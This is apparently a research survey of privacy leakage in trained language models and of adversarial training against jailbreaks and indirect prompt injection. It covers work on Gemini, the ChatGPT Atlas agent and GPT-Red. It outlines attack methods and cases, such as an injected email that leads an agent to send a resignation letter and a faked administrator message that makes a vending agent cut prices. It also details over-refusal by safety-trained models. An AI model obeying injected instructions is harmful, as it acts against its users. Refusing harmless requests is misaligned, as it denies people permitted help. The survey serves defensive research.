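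Flattening alone cannot explain the errors, because DP also flattened predictions on older articles from GPT-J's pretraining data, and accuracy there hardly changed. On those articles, the sets of likely tokens in the DP and non-private models overlapped by about 71%, compared with 62% on the new articles. The errors may therefore come from changes in which tokens are likely. However, the difference in overlap is modest, and the evidence is only correlational.

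Some errors recurred when the models wrote several articles on one topic. Both DP models described AlphaEvolve, an AI system, as a video game, and one of them repeatedly wrote that the game had two types of enemies. Checking whether several answers agree would not catch an error like this.

Perplexity, a common measure of utility in DP research, misses much of the damage. It measures how well a model predicts text on average across all tokens, and lower is better. Most tokens are ordinary words, so the few that carry facts have little effect on the average. In a 20-token sentence with one date, cutting the date's probability from 50% to 5% raises perplexity by only 12%. The DP models' articles often had lower perplexity than the non-private model's, despite containing more errors.

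The researchers also trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, repeating each 1 to 60 times per pass for 15 passes. Without DP, the pretrained model learned even the facts it saw once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, or 900 in total, to learn a fact, and at ε = 13 it learned none. These thresholds do not apply to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2 because its huge dataset and batches reduce the relative effect of the noise. But the results suggest that a hospital or law firm with a small dataset would struggle to teach a model new facts privately.

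### Fine-tuning with DP leaves the pretraining data exposed

Fine-tuning GPT-J with DP left its knowledge from pretraining almost intact. Any private text that a model memorized during pretraining also remains almost intact after such fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) warned in *Position* that calling such a model "privacy-preserving" is therefore misleading.

Web text can be sensitive, although developers often treat it as harmless because it is public. Researchers who put their email address on a paper expect readers to write to them about the paper, and people also post information about others without asking. A "private" model can still leak a person's details if they were in a dataset that the privacy guarantee didn't cover, and that person is unlikely to be satisfied with this explanation.

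Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* using Pythia 1B, another model trained on the Pile. They fine-tuned it with DP and counted how many pretraining passages it still reproduced word for word. The count stayed above 460 for most fine-tuning methods and privacy budgets. Only prefix tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs and leaves the original weights unchanged, clearly reduced the count, but it was still about 430 at ε = 0.1.

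They also attacked the fine-tuning data with membership inference. They measured success by how often the attack ranks a random example from the fine-tuning data above a random example from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strongest attack assumes the attacker can train a similar model on similar data. Without DP, it averaged at least 0.98. At ε = 8, it averaged 0.78 on data resembling the pretraining text and 0.73 on other data. An attacker who had only the original public model scored 0.55 on the first kind of data and 0.51 on the second.

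Those results are well within the guarantee, since ε = 8 allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 3,000. At ε = 0.1, however, the strongest attack still averaged 0.61 to 0.64, although a correct guarantee of that size should limit it to about 0.55. Part of the measured signal probably comes from the test setup, which weakens the paper's recommendation to use ε below 0.1. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) concludes that DP sometimes reduces leakage more than the alternatives but is unstable, sensitive to training settings and prone to reducing utility.

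Later training can make memorized data easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts questions, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces the correct ones. They trained models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses or other private details. Before and after training, they asked each model for the email addresses of 200 people in a public archive of messages from Enron, a failed US energy company. They excluded addresses with the most obvious patterns, such as firstname.lastname.

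| Model | Correct addresses before | Correct addresses after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 |

DeepSeek's refusal rate did not change, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the problem.

The increase is probably real, but its size is less certain. Zhang and Mireshghallah report results from the training checkpoint that leaked the most, which biases the estimate upward. As a control, they asked for 100 invented addresses, and the models produced none. But the invented addresses contained arbitrary numbers, which made them harder to guess than real ones. A separate test gives better evidence of recall. When asked only to list Enron addresses, DeepSeek gave 83 real ones after training, up from 50, and 82% of its answers were real both times. The study covers only one archive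 and one type of personal data.

Applying DP to this reinforcement learning would not have helped, because it would have protected only the 1,052 harmless questions. DP during pretraining would have limited the leak, but only for addresses that appeared in few records.

### Preference data and reinforcement learning

The data for these later stages can be private too. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who asks a chatbot about changing their medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. A preference record contains this prompt, two candidate answers and the user's choice between them. The amount of noise needed in training depends on which parts of the record the developer wants to protect.

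In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) protect only the choice of which of two answers is preferred. Direct preference optimization trains a model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. Reversing a choice changes the gradient along only one direction, so their method, PrivDPO, doesn't need to add noise to every weight. It randomly rescales each example's contribution, sometimes reversing its sign, while keeping the average update correct.

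One test measured how often a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model favored the answer that people had preferred, where guessing gives 50%. Training without differential privacy reached about 64%. PrivDPO reached 63.6% at ε = 1 and 59.4% at ε = 0.5, while DP-SGD reached only 55% at ε = 16, a much weaker privacy guarantee. PrivDPO also worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters and added almost no training time. But it assumes that the prompt and both answers are already public, so it would hide which answer a person preferred but not a diagnosis mentioned in the text.

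Cho and Sun protect the whole record. They apply DP only to the reward model, which learns to score answers, and then use its scores to choose among answers from a public model. This last step is post-processing, so it uses no more of the privacy budget. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in 58.9% of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Methods that trained the chatbot itself with DP scored about 52% to 53%. This test compares a reward model with finished chatbots, so it does not measure how much better the final answers would be.

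In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the private data is the training problem, which might be an unpublished exam question. A public program checks the answers, so there is no reward model to protect. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) offer what they believe is the first differential privacy guarantee for this kind of training. The model writes eight answers to each problem, so clipping each answer's gradient separately would let one problem influence an update eight times. Their method instead combines the eight gradients and clips the result once.

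On the math problem sets MATH and GSM8K, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights improved 85% and 90% as much with differentially private training at ε = 8 as it did with non-private training. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it improved only 45% as much. The math results are encouraging, but the model was small and had little to gain from training on math. The privacy guarantee covers each training problem separately, so it is weaker for a person who contributed many.

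Researchers are still working out how much reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards leaks without differential privacy. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found traces of training prompts in models' responses to them. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found little signal for attacks that use the probability a model assigns to the reference answer, probably because this training never shows the model that text. In the same experiment, however, training widened the accuracy gap between 64 training problems and 64 others from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. An auditor who checks only these probabilities could therefore miss a leak that is visible in the model's answers.

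### Privacy risks outside the guarantee

DP training does not protect secrets that enter the model later, through a prompt. If a company puts a password in its system prompt, the model can repeat it no matter how small ε was. DP also does not control who sees the user's messages. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the largest models do not fit on personal devices, so people who want to use them must send their private data to another company. Access controls, or a smaller model on the user's device, address these risks more directly.

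DP also does not stop a model from inferring things about a person. A model can learn from thousands of other people's records that a certain drug treats Parkinson's disease, then infer that a user who mentions the drug probably has the disease. The model could make the same inference if the user's data had never been in the training set, so the inference does not violate the DP guarantee.

Information repeated across many records is also largely unprotected. Removing duplicates does not always help, because a rumor about someone can spread across a hundred websites in different words. Even user-level DP would not solve this, because it limits what a model learns from each contributor, and the person harmed by the rumor may have contributed nothing.

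## Training open models to resist jailbreaks

Adversarial training makes jailbreaks harder by training the model on inputs that defeat its refusals. Differential privacy does not protect against jailbreaks. Researchers have tested adversarial training in detail on open-weight models because they can read and change the weights. Most models in these experiments have 2 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models.

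### The training objective

The training program needs two sets of examples. Each entry in the safety set has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h that complies with it, and a safe answer s, usually a refusal. Each entry in the utility set has an ordinary prompt u and a good answer v. For each harmful request, the program searches for the change δ* that most raises the chance of the harmful answer:

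δ* = the δ that maximizes log p_θ(h | x + δ), with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r.

It then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce

α · E[log p_θ(h | x + δ*) − log p_θ(s | x + δ*)] − E[log p_θ(v | u)].

This is the objective of continuous adversarial training (CAT), a method that Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. p_θ(h | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer h to the prompt x. The model represents each token of the prompt as a list of numbers, and δᵢ is the change to the list for token i. The radius r caps the size of each change. E averages over the safety set in the first term and the utility set in the second. The constant α sets how much safety counts relative to ordinary behavior.

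Halving the probability of the harmful answer improves the first term as much as doubling the probability of the safe one. The second term rewards good answers to ordinary prompts. Without it, the model could do well by refusing everything, since the safety set contains no harmless requests. But the second term protects only behavior that the utility set covers, so a model can still learn to refuse harmless prompts that look different from the ones in that set.

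### Searching in text, embeddings or hidden layers

The most direct approach is to search for attacks in text, as *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) did with a method called R2D2. Prompts are made of whole tokens, so a text search cannot adjust them gradually and has to test a very large number of candidates. Finding one attack from scratch took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center GPU, so R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and improved eight of them before each update to the model. Even so, 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s.

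The automated attack used in R2D2 training succeeded 5.9% of the time on the finished model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller for attacks that work differently, such as those that use another LLM to rewrite the request.

CAT searches for attacks in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. Because these numbers can change by any small amount, the program can calculate which direction makes the harmful answer more likely and take ten steps that way. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 20 passes through the model for each attack, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. In a later experiment, CAT took 13 to 16 minutes on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

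Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for attacks in a model's hidden layers by changing the numbers that one layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues reasoned that hidden layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so a change there could stand in for a whole class of prompts. They combined LAT at four layers with an embedding search. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of the most effective attack fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. However, the researchers still found new jailbreaks by hand.

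Their training used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The number of passes overstates the practical saving because GPUs can process many text candidates in parallel.

### Why robustness may not carry over to real prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on altered embeddings with CAT helps models resist text attacks, even though most of those embeddings correspond to no text and attackers who use a chatbot can send only text. The same fine-tuning without embedding attacks did not make the model more robust. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and to text attacks, though the p-value implies that they compared only four models.

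Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a partial explanation. They analyze a simplified transformer that receives N solved examples of a regression problem and must solve another. An attacker may alter M of the examples by up to ρ each. They prove that after training with embedding changes of radius r, the model's error under attack is at most

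A · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + r⁴) + B,

where A and B are constants and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. A larger r makes this limit smaller, so training against changes to the embeddings can protect against changes to the input. But a limit can fall without the actual error falling, and a real chatbot is far more complicated than this model.

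Even a perfect search around each training prompt would miss requests that are worded very differently. Adversarially trained models can refuse a complex automated attack yet comply when a user translates the request or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) attributes this to training sets that cover too little of natural language. In its experiments, applying CAT to 1,600 varied harmful prompts generated by another language model made the models substantially more robust than earlier methods did. *MixAT* (2025) instead combines text and embedding searches, which generalized better in its experiments than either one alone.

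Results also depend on how researchers run the attacks. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested CAT on Llama 2 7B against an attack in which another LLM repeatedly rewrites the request. The attack's success rate rose from 11% to 31% after training. Fu and Wang tested the same attack on the same model and found that the rate fell from 24% to 13%.

### What CAT costs in utility

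Fu and Wang also trained six models with CAT. The attack success rates below are averages across six attacks. Utility is how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for answer length, so 50% means equal quality.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 8% | 77% | 37% |
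| Mistral 7B | 60% | 5% | 91% | 16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 12% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 2% | 86% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 13% | 91% | 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 22% | 6% | 64% | 42% |

Every model became safer and less useful, but the trade-off varied widely. Qwen lost 14 points of utility while its attack success rate fell by 41 points. Mistral lost 75 points of utility, which would make it close to useless as an assistant. The utility score counts both refusals and poor answers against a model, so it cannot show which caused the loss.

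The theoretical limit is smallest when none of the singular values is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang also tried a version of CAT that penalizes their spread. It raised Vicuna's utility to 65% and Mistral's to 29%, though attacks on them succeeded slightly more often, and it lowered Llama 3.1's utility to 30%. This version also reduced α from 0.5 to 0.1, which by itself puts more weight on ordinary behavior. Varying the strength of the penalty had little effect, so the penalty may not be what helped Vicuna and Mistral.

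### CHASE: training an attacker and a defender together

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to attack another. The attacker is Hermes 4 14B, and the defender is Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker starts without examples of jailbreaks and learns, through reinforcement learning, to rewrite harmful requests so that the defender answers them in detail. The reward also depends on whether the answer serves the original request, so the attacker gains nothing by making the request harmless.

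The defender then trains in two stages. The first is reinforcement learning on about 800 harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. The reward is 0 for complying and at least 0.55 for refusing, with more if the defender explains why and points the user to something safe. This method compares several responses to each prompt, but the defender initially complied with the rewrites almost every time, so it had few refusals to learn from. After this stage, it refused 48% of the rewrites.

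For the second stage, the researchers sampled many responses from the defender and fine-tuned it on its best refusals. When the defender produced no refusal, another model wrote one. The fine-tuning data had three equal parts: refusals of rewrites, refusals of direct requests, and helpful answers to prompts from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions.

They tested the defender on five types of attack that it had not trained on. As a control, they trained a second defender the same way, but only on prompts from one of these types, repeated rewriting. Scores range from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer, and each is averaged across two sets of 100 harmful requests.

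| Type of attack | Before training | CHASE defender | Control defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting by an LLM that sees the refusals | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Branching search by an LLM | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

CHASE's robustness carried over well to three of the five attacks. The control defender became much better at resisting the attack it trained on but improved little against the others. Since only the attack data differed, the variety of attacks in training probably explains CHASE's broader protection. The paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker's training requests included some from JailbreakBench, one of the two test sets. If they did, the test is weaker evidence of robustness to new harmful requests, though the attack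 methods would still be new to the defender.

Repeated rewriting, an adaptive attack, remained effective against the CHASE defender, which refused only 15% of the attack's prompts on one test set and 11% on the other. The same defender had a 0% attack success rate on stored prompts that this type of attack had produced against another model. The two tests used different judges, but such a large gap suggests that the test on stored prompts greatly overstates the protection.

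Two more rounds of training reduced the average score to 0.16 and then 0.12. After the third round, the defender refused almost half of the repeated-rewriting prompts. Markasserithodi and colleagues do not say how often the defender refused harmless prompts after these later rounds, so it may have refused more of those too.

### Harmless prompts that CHASE refuses

After the first round, the defender refused none of 100 new prompts from Alpaca. However, it answered only 44.4% of the 250 prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but superficially resemble harmful ones. This rate varied widely between categories.

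| Category of harmless prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy questions about public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words that also have a violent meaning | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against real groups | 44% |
| Real discrimination against invented groups | 40% |
| Violent-sounding words about harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy questions about fictional characters | 16% |
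| Harmless contexts such as games and stories | 8% |

Each category has only 25 prompts, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 96% and 8% is large, at 24 answers versus 2. Markasserithodi and colleagues explain that their attacker had settled on fiction and role play, so the defender learned to treat those as warning signs. That fits the two lowest categories. Prompts with figurative language or harmless targets need not involve fiction, so the defender probably also reacts to violent words.

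The researchers give no XSTest scores for the model before training, so it may already have made some of these refusals. However, Coalson and Hong found that Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, answered 98% of a sample of 50 XSTest prompts, so CHASE probably caused most of the refusals.

The defender's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Math, science and humanities questions accounted for most of the drop, while scores on coding and information extraction barely fell. False refusals probably don't explain the worse answers to math questions, so the training seems to have damaged other abilities too.

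### How much of the loss comes from the training data

Some false refusals come from accidental patterns in the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that harmful requests in common training sets tend to be blunt commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. Many standard benchmarks miss the false refusals because they test the model without chat formatting, and it refuses much less often that way.

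In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran a more controlled test. They tried each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times on Llama 3 8B and kept the 2,388 that worked sometimes but not always. They then fine-tuned the model on its own safe responses to the half that had worked most often. In another version, they alternated these jailbreaks with harmless prompts written in the same style.

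| Training data | Attack success | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Fine-tuning on plain harmless prompts raised refusals only slightly, so the jailbreak data caused most of the increase. Adding the lookalikes removed more than half of that increase but let a few more attacks through. The remaining false refusals could reflect a conflict between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts, or the model may have needed more or better lookalikes.

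The choice of harmless training data matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 generic Alpaca prompts with 248 harmless prompts containing the words and phrases that had come to trigger refusals. Training with the Alpaca prompts left strong over-refusal, while the smaller set gave a much better balance between safety and utility. CHASE also used Alpaca for its harmless examples, which may explain why it refused no Alpaca prompts but more than half of XSTest.

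The wording of the safe answer matters too. CAT trains models toward one fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that." *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement of refusal from the explanation of why the request is harmful, and finds that the statement causes false refusals. Training only on the explanations reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe.

Comparisons between methods also suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. Across Coalson and Hong's five models, average attack success fell from 28% without extra training to 4.5% with CAT and 2.1% with LAT. The models answered 92% of the XSTest prompts without extra training, 46% with CAT and 61% with LAT. LAT was both safer and more helpful than CAT, so CAT's extra refusals were not necessary for its robustness.

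Coalson and Hong's own method did better still, with 1.6% attack success and 80% of XSTest prompts answered. It repeatedly finds an internal signal that the model relies on to refuse, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. But their training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which gave their method an advantage on this test. On Gemma 2 2B, they varied the weight of the term that preserves ordinary behavior. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless prompts answered from 41% to 95%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

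Making a fairly robust model more robust can still reduce its utility. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) changes CAT to concentrate on the attacks that the model handles worst. In essence, it replaces the average loss E[L] with t · log E[exp(L/t)], which is close to the average when t is large and close to the worst case when t is small. On Llama 3 8B, one way of setting t stopped every attack in the test, but the model then answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. Another way of setting t reduced attack success from 6.3% to 4.5% with almost no loss of utility.

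Better data cannot remove every conflict. If a novelist and an attacker send identical prompts asking for working instructions as part of a story, the model has to treat them alike. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend CHASE's refusals partly on these grounds, citing earlier research in which 90% of jailbreak prompts in circulation used role play. But this argument justifies refusing only those requests whose answers would be dangerous outside the story. Most of the fictional prompts in XSTest ask for nothing dangerous, so refusing them makes the model less useful without protecting anyone.

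## Training Gemini and GPT models to ignore instructions hidden in data

A model can safely refuse a jailbreak, but refusal is a poor response to an indirect prompt injection because the user has done nothing wrong and still wants the task done. If someone asks an agent to summarize an email that contains a planted instruction, the agent should ignore the instruction and summarize the rest. Google and OpenAI have used adversarial training to teach this behavior to models that the public uses.

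### How Google built the training set

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that had worked in its own tests (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). In a typical test, the conversation already contains a secret, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar invitation in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the secret out. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working call to the email or calendar tool with the correct secret in it. The attacker can't see the conversation, so the same text has to work in many conversations.

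The researchers built the training set in three steps:

1. They generated a large set of realistic conversations with different tools, topics and secrets, so that Gemini would not learn to resist injections in only one setting.
2. They ran three automated attacks to find injections that worked. Another LLM then used these as examples to write many thousands more, in different styles and for different situations.
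3. For each successful injection, they produced a corrected response. They added a warning to the prompt that told Gemini not to expose private information, ran the conversation again and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier then compared each response with the user's request, and they kept only those that carried out the request and ignored the injection.

Fine-tuning on these responses in effect teaches Gemini to behave as if the warning were always there. Because Gemini wrote the responses itself, they stay close to its normal output, which Shi and colleagues hoped would limit damage to its other abilities. Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the third step because it rewards good responses instead of training the model to copy them.

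The training set included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar tests show how well the training carries over to a tool it did not cover.

### What the 47% reduction means

The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 with an undefended Gemini 2.0, using the smaller Flash version of each. They ran the same three attacks that had produced the training data, this time adapting them to each model. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) has an LLM rewrite an injection in several ways and drop the weakest versions. Actor-Critic uses one LLM to write injections and another to suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make success more likely. The table gives the success rate of each attack's best injection for stealing a passport number.

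| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 |
| Email (in training) | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 25.4 |
| Email (in training) | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 70.6 |
| Calendar (not in training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 5.4 |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 37.2 |
| Calendar (not in training) | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 98.6 |

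Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, measured in percentage points. The six drops average 47.2 points. The mean success rate fell from 89.4% to 42.1%, a 53% reduction relative to the original rate.

The drop varies widely between attacks. Beam Search accounts for about 60% of the total, and the other two attacks have an average drop of only 29 points. A real attacker can choose the method that works best, which is TAP for both tools. Against Gemini 2.5, a single calendar invitation written by TAP would steal the passport number in about 19 of 20 conversations. TAP found that invitation with 2,160 queries to the model, half as many as it needed for its best one against Gemini 2.0.

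An unfamiliar tool cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two attacks also became much less successful with the calendar. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater capability partly offset the training, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. They did not test a Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training, so the results don't show how much of the difference between the two models came from the training and how much from other changes.

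A static test gave a much more favorable result. The researchers optimized injections against Gemini 2.0 and ran 1,799 prompts containing them on both models. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though the prompts used five tools that were absent from the adversarial training. They write that without the adaptive attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because the static rate averages over many injections, while each adaptive rate is for the single best one.

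### Adding a warning to the prompt

Shi and colleagues also tested the warning from step 3 as a defense in its own right, placing it after the retrieved data and just before Gemini responds. These are TAP's success rates in the calendar scenario:

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no adversarial training | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, with adversarial training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

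Combining the warning with adversarial training worked better than either defense alone, and Shi and colleagues present this as evidence for using several layers of defense. But the 10.8% for the warning alone comes from the older model. They did not test the warning on a Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training, where the result might also have been about 6%, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training adds.

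Their earlier experiments on Gemini 1.5 make this quite plausible. Explaining prompt injection in the prompt and giving examples reduced the success rate of injections generated by Actor-Critic from 97.6% to 89% on the smaller Flash model, but from 98.2% to 14.6% on the more capable Pro model. Gemini 2.5 may likewise benefit more from a warning than Gemini 2.0 does, with or without adversarial training.

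The table shows that the warning had a far larger effect than the training in this scenario, lowering TAP's success rate by 89 points on Gemini 2.0 and 88 on Gemini 2.5. The training used responses that Gemini had written when given the warning, but it apparently taught Gemini little of that behavior for the calendar tool.

The warning forbids sharing private information, which is what these attacks try to make Gemini do, so it may not help against injections with other goals, such as deleting a file or making a payment. It could also stop Gemini from sending a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to. On Gemini 2.0 with the warning, TAP succeeded only 1.2% of the time when its injections were not tuned to the warning, but more often when they were. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the warning probably overfits to their simple tests, in which the attacker needs only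 one extra tool call.

### Did Gemini 2.5 become less useful?

Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities. The only general performance score they published for Gemini 2.5 is 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. This score matched other leading models at the time.

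That score is good evidence that the training didn't badly damage Gemini as a chatbot. The open models in earlier experiments with continuous adversarial training lost 14 to 75 points of utility, and a loss near the top of that range would almost certainly have shown up in the votes. But the score doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because LMArena compared Gemini 2.5 with other companies' models, not with a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without this step.

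LMArena is also a poor measure of the false refusals this training might cause. Sometimes a user wants an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a colleague's email listing the steps for filing an expense claim. A model that had learned to distrust every instruction in an email would fail at this task but could still score well in ordinary conversation.

There is reason to expect a smaller loss than in the open models, because the injection examples were one part of a much larger training mixture and the corrected responses completed the user's task instead of refusing. The researchers say Gemini's training mixture now includes their data because the results were favorable. That suggests Google's own checks found no serious problem, but outsiders can't examine those checks.

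### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can click, type and use websites where the user is logged in, so it may come across a prompt injection on almost any page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains an LLM to find such injections before outsiders do.

OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning. Before finalizing an injection, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has more information than an outside attacker would.

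In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps. Google's published Gemini tests required only one extra tool call.

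When the attacker finds a new kind of injection, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently work. By December 2025, the company had released a version trained this way to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt.

OpenAI described its method but gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so its account doesn't show how much safer Atlas became. The company says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and it advises people to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to give it narrow tasks.

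### GPT-Red: training attackers and defenders together

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger version of this approach. OpenAI built an attacker, GPT-Red, from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent main models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) call this the largest documented safety training run.

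GPT-Red trained alongside a varied group of defender models. Each round works as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and one place where GPT-Red may write, such as a search result or the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, studies what happened and revises it until it is ready to submit a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn no reward.
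4. The defender meets the final attack partway through its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the original task.
5. The program updates both models by reinforcement learning.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared this method with training against a fixed attacker. The defender became more robust, and faster, when the attacker was learning too. This held even when the fixed attacker could also test its drafts.

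OpenAI later used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, which was not one of these defenders. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red to the public.

#### GPT-Red compared with human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition that GPT-Red had not seen in training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

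Some of that gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to test and revise its attacks. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without access to the defender did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still, so its training helped too. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since a person may think of a scenario or type of attack that it never produces.

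GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, it made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack on the live agent included false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

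#### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI's most prominent results are for direct prompt injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. On OpenAI's hardest test for these attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the older model, but The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, identifies it as GPT-5.5. OpenAI also doesn't give the two failure rates, so the sixfold drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 6% to 1%.

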